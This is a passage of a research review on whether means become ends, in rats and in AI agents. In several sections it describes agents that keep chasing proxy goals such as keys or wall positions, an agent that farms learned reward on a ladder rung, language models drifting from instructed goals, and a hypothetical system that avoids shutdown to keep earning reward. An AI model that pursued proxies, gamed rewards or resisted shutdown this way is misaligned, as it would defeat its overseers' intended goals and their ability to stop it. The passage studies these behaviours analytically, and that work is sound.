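Collins accepts that a third, value-based process may be involved. Adding one made her model fit worse, but the larger model could still reproduce the pattern of errors, and other tasks might show value learning more clearly. Neither study tested whether subjects keep working for a devalued reward. I think the two studies are good evidence that repetition strengthens some responses without relying on value, but they don't show how much of an overtrained rat's pressing this explains.

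### Working for a cue after its reward has lost its worth

Both theories predict that an overtrained rat will keep pressing a familiar lever. They differ over new responses, because repetition can't strengthen something an animal has never done. In conditioned reinforcement, an animal learns a new response to obtain a cue that used to come with reward.

The crucial experiment is by Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar solution. The experimenters then devalued the sugar by pairing it with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats still learned to press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar.

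A rat that valued the cue only as a step towards sugar should not have pressed for it. Daw and colleagues suggest that the planner and the cache may work together here. The planner predicts that pressing will produce the cue, stops searching at that point, and takes the cue's value from the cache. If so, a stored value can set a goal for new actions as well as keep an old one going.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, investigated how a cue gets this power. Their rats learned that sound A came before sound B and that B came before food pellets. When the rats learned about the food first, they later pressed a lever to hear A. When they learned that A led to B first, before B meant anything to them, they didn't press for A. They still looked for food when they heard A, so they had evidently learned the connection. The update rule explains the difference,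 because the target for A is the stored value of B, which was high in the first case and zero in the second.

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues from the 2005 experiment that a means can become an end. In his view, the cue's stored value had made it something the rat treats as worth pursuing in itself. He suggests that this is useful because planning all the way to food or safety is often too hard, so it helps to aim for something that usually leads there. Money would be an example. This account could fit Allport's businessman, who keeps pursuing profit after he no longer needs what it buys.

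A conditioned reinforcer meets part of the working definition of something intrinsically valued. The rats pursued the cue even when the sugar was no longer worth having, and they used a new action to get it. But pressing a lever takes a rat very little effort. A stronger test would require the rat to give up a food it still likes, or cross an unpleasant barrier, to get the cue.

Rigoli notes that animals gradually stop working for a cue that keeps appearing without reward. The update rule also predicts this, since each unrewarded appearance moves the stored value towards zero. The cue's value therefore looks more like an outdated estimate of reward than an end in itself. Rigoli points out that ordinary conditioned responses can return after they have died away, for instance when the animal meets the cue in a different place, but researchers don't yet know whether the same is true of working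 for a cue.

A longer chain of cues might make a stored value more independent of the original reward. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Rescorla paired one cue with food and then a second cue with the first. After the food lost its value, animals stopped responding to the first cue but still responded to the second. These responses were automatic, however, and nobody has yet tested whether animals will work to get the second cue after the food loses its value.

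### Actions that change only after a taste

Rats may have to taste a devalued food again before they cut back on an action that comes well before eating, as the sugar experiments by Balleine and colleagues showed. Psychologists call this incentive learning. A 1995 experiment had shown the same pattern with hunger instead of illness. Rats performed two actions in sequence to get food pellets. After being fed until they were full, they cut back on the second action straight away, but they cut back on the first only if they had already eaten the pellets while full.

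The standard explanation is that the rats planned correctly but used an outdated value for the food. The second action may change immediately because it happens close to the food, where cues linked with food directly affect how vigorously the rat responds.

Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the planner already has the right value, but its estimate is too uncertain for it to take control from the cache. Tasting the food reduces that uncertainty. Testing rats whose caching system is damaged could show which explanation is right. If Daw and colleagues are correct, these rats should not need to taste the food, because the planner would have no competitor, whereas on the standard explanation they would still need to.

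One earlier finding favours the standard explanation. In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, rats that had pressed a lever for sugar solution in only one session also had to taste it again before devaluation affected their pressing. After so little training, the planner should have been in control. Daw and colleagues could answer that the planner's estimate of the sugar's value would still be very uncertain after one session.

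Under both explanations, the first action has not become an end in itself. If the standard explanation is right, the rat still performs that action to get food, but is wrong about how much it wants the food. If Daw and colleagues are right, the rat is following an old stored value. The rats also show no sign of pursuing the action for its own sake, since they cut back on it once they have eaten the food in their new state.

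Incentive learning complicates the case for conditioned reinforcement. A rat might work for a cue because it has not yet learned that the sugar now disgusts it. In that case, the cue would still be a means to something the rat wants. To rule this out, experimenters have to let the animals taste the food again after it has made them ill. This happens automatically if they pair the food with illness more than once.

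## Could an AI system come to value what was only a means?

Many AI agents learn through update rules much like the one for stored values, so an agent could keep pursuing something after it stops leading to reward. Judging whether the agent values that thing requires distinguishing between the reward used in training, the value estimates learned from it, and the policy that determines the agent's actions.

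### Reward, value estimates and policy

The reward is a number that the training program calculates, such as 10 points for reaching a coin. In the widely used actor-critic methods, one part of the agent, the critic, learns to estimate future reward, and these estimates are stored values. Another part, the actor, is the policy, and only it picks the moves. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor during training.

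Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent's reward, critic and policy can each favour something different. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where only the coin brought reward. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, because its policy was to move right.

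The training method doesn't settle how the finished agent makes its choices either, because a network trained by a model-free method may still learn to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found this in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues had already reported that agents of this type do better with extra computing time, as a planner would.

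Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes revised a route that would not have worked. The researchers then altered the activity so that it represented a longer route than the agent would normally take. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent walked the longer way in 90 to 99% of trials and pushed a box the longer way in 56 to 81%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34%.

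This agent was therefore doing more than reacting to familiar positions. But an agent can plan how to reach a goal without being able to give the goal up. Pushing boxes onto targets had always earned a reward in training, and the experiment did not test what the agent would do if it no longer did.

Developers usually fix a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before they deploy it. The deployed agent then receives no reward and can't learn from the lack of it, so the fact that it keeps acting without reward is no evidence that it values the means. To test for that, researchers have to change what the outcome is worth, or make the means useless, and see whether the behaviour changes.

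### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues studied what happens when a means becomes partly useless, using Keys and Chests, a game Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. Reaching a chest with a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

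In the test mazes, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. The extra keys earned nothing, and fetching them delayed the remaining rewards, which counted for less the later they came. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in the top right corner, and left chests unopened. The paper's main text gives no rates for either behaviour.

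One explanation is that the agent never learned when to stop collecting keys. Training never produced a surplus of keys, so fetching every key in sight was always right, and the agent had no chance to learn that a key's usefulness depends on how many chests are left. The other explanation is that training led the agent to pursue keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this objective because keys came more often than rewards and went along with them. However, they use "objective" to mean whatever goal the behaviour appears to serve, and they accept that other objectives might fit the same behaviour.

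The agent meets part of the working definition of intrinsic valuing. The mazes were new, so it wasn't repeating a memorised series of turns, and it sometimes left chests unopened to pursue keys. But it had practised finding its way to visible keys. It never had to learn a new kind of action to get one, whereas rats learned to press a lever for a cue that had once come with sugar. A desire for keys and a general tendency to approach anything that looks like a key would explain its pursuit of the pictures equally well. The simpler explanation is that the policy never learned when to stop pursuing keys, though the experiment doesn't rule out that the agent came to value them.

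Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how much experience of surplus keys an agent needs before it stops over-collecting them (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on a random mix, agents kept over-collecting keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys.

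They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to correct the mistake. Suppose one maze in a thousand has surplus keys, and returns (total rewards, with later ones counting for less) run from 0 to 1. Failing completely in those mazes lowers a policy's average return by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can leave the mistake in place.

The researchers' remedy was to train the agent more often on mazes where it has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, the most flexible version of this method prevented the mistake even when only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. In practice, a training program usually has to estimate the best return, for example from the best result so far in that maze. With this estimate, the method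 did worse than ordinary training.

The estimate failed because an agent seldom opens all the chests by chance when chests are rare. Suppose a maze has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. The program then skips the mazes in which the agent would learn to stop collecting keys.

These results fit a policy that had not learned when to stop, since more practice with surplus keys corrected the behaviour. But the same practice could have weakened a real preference for keys, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

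### Language models with a means in the prompt

Language models can be drawn to keys without training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in a text maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

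The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On average, only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key.

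Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. They had prompted the model to do the task and had not rewarded it for collecting keys, so the result shows attraction to an object that looks like a goal, but doesn't show that reward turned a means into an end. Picking up the key also required no extra steps on the path that contained it.

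Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models could stop pursuing a goal they had been given explicitly as a means. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions were to reduce the emissions of the companies the fund owned, but first to maximise profit until the fund reached a set size. It then had to buy shares in low-emission companies and sell those in high-emission ones.

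The models, all from 2024, differed widely. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying the right shares, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes kept a few of the old ones. The models were generally more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless filler of the same length, which caused much less drift. They also kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies and actions with random strings. The more random strings the models had seen, the worse they did afterwards, and the models most prone to drift in the main experiment tended to be the worst affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the models were partly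 continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. This is closer to the value-free habits that come from repetition than to newly valuing profit. The drift also leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation would start without it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models consistently resisted drift in the original set-up but often remained vulnerable to influence from what was already in their context. The goals in that study still came from a prompt, and neither study tests whether training by reward can turn a means into a lasting goal.

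### A devaluation test for trained agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose an outcome-devaluation experiment for AI agents. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour: weak goal-directed control, which de Wit and colleagues favour, and excessively strong habits.

The experimenter would reward an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that it no longer counts. Both copies would respond to the cues again without feedback, as the rats did. Finally, the experimenter would silence the network pathway that leads straight from cue to response, and the two explanations predict different results.

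| | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent keep responding for the worthless outcome? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Well |
| Does silencing the pathway make it sensitive to the outcome's worth again? | No | Yes |

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the silencing, because a simple task can be solved in many ways and a language model may have read how people with habits behave. To check for the second possibility, they would give an untrained copy a written account of the training. If that copy behaved the same way, the result could come from reading about habits. Silencing avoids this problem because it changes the network but not the text it reads. However, it only works if the experimenter can find separate pathways for habits and goal-directed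 choices, which a network may not have.

No one appears to have published this experiment as of early December 2026. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced similar states in them. Only three compared rival theories, and those dealt with psychosis, depression and learned helplessness.

Setting the reward to zero without also changing the response is harder in a network than in a rat. An experimenter can take away the rat's lever before devaluing the food, but in a network the same weights may affect both the response and the value of its outcome, so further training on the outcome could weaken the response itself. Telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless avoids this problem, but only works for agents that understand language.

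The test also assumes that the agent works harder for outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that seven language models did not reliably do so. The models wrote essays and did other tasks under pairs of prompts that differed only in what success would bring, such as lives saved in one country or another. Judges who had not seen the promised outcomes compared the work. An agent that never worked harder for an outcome it preferred would also ignore devaluation, even if it had not formed a habit.

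Even a clear result would show only whether the behaviour was habitual or goal-directed. To test whether an agent valued keys for their own sake, an experimenter could make chests worthless and then put a key where the agent could get it only by learning a new action and giving up some other reward. An agent that kept getting keys under these conditions would meet the working definition much better than the agents in Keys and Chests did.

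### When the reward itself treats a means as an end

In Keys and Chests, the policy went wrong even though the reward was correct. A means can also become an end because of a mistake in the reward. Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices how much reward to give. But people often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who dislikes vegetables but picks them over ice cream for her health. An assistant might wrongly conclude that she prefers their taste.

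A common way of learning rewards is to assume that people choose between short sequences of events by the reward they contain. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the reward they expect afterwards. They prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and enough comparisons link all the situations, the method learns each situation's value plus a constant, instead of its reward.

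Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues describe a task with three states: a waiting state with no reward, an intermediate state where the agent loses 1 point per step, and a goal state with a large reward. From the intermediate state, the agent can either stay or move to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. If the agent always moves straight from the intermediate state to the goal, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

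Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, because people rightly see it as progress. Completing the round earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 points per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result in this task.

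More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward *r̂* that mixes the true reward *r* with the value *V*:

*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

The degree of confusion between the two is β, a number between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out rescaling that doesn't affect which policy is best. However small β is, the agent will get stuck in the intermediate state if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The danger arises when the agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can easily stay at a valuable step on the way.

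Something similar had already happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward model based on human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward model gave points for being there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI system whose users want it to shut down. If the reward model gave points for steps towards shutdown, the system could earn more by staying on and repeating them.

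Here the training reward treats as an end something that a person valued only as a means. The agent may never have treated it as a means, so this differs somewhat from the change Allport described. The mistake is also harder to correct than an outdated stored value. A rat's stored value for a cue falls when the cue keeps appearing without reward, but an agent on the ladder keeps receiving the reward that holds it there. Designers can reward progress safely in some cases. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best, but their method doesn't remove the confusion between means and ends from rewards learned from people's choices.

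### Is a means likely to become an end?

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), call the process by which an instrumental goal becomes intrinsic "intrinsification". They argue that if certain conditions often accompany an AI system's success, the system may come to seek those conditions for their own sake. They add that this drift can happen only if the system keeps adapting after its initial training. A model with fixed weights could still have acquired such a goal during training, and further training gives a model more chances to acquire one.

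In the 2018 chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues argue from how brains learn that an AI system could come to value what was only a means. In people, whatever predicts reward can become rewarding, which is how they learn to pursue money. An AI system with a similar motivation system might change its goals as unpredictably as people do.

A planner with fixed, explicit final goals would work out what money is worth each time from what it could buy, so money would lose its worth as soon as it stopped helping the planner reach those goals. The planner would also have a reason to keep valuing money only as a means. If it came to want money for itself, it would sometimes choose money over its final goals and so achieve them less well.

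That argument shows why a planner would not choose to turn a means into an end, but it doesn't rule out training doing so without the planner's choice. It also assumes that training has already produced a system with explicit final goals. Working everything out each time also takes a lot of computation. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they learn from a substitute for it. Training may therefore favour some attachment to means, even when the designers want none.

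Herd and colleagues doubt that fixed goals are the safer design, because the designers would have to specify the goals exactly and a system might interpret them differently as its understanding of the world changed. They give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. On their account, helping the poor began as a means to a religious end and survived because it had acquired a value of its own. They suggest that a system might use stored values to decide what to think about and full planning to decide what to do.

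*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers two kinds of goal that training might give Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the work of research engineers and whose developers keep training it. One is a lasting drive to gather resources or learn new things, since doing so helps with many tasks. The other is a goal that merely went along with reward, such as raising any score it sees. Kokotajlo's main objection is that following the developers' written instructions would also earn high reward, so the system might learn that goal instead. The three forecasters put the chance that goals of either kind would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour at 50%, 80% and 50%. Those figures don't give the chance of intrinsification, since they also cover goals that were never a means to anything.
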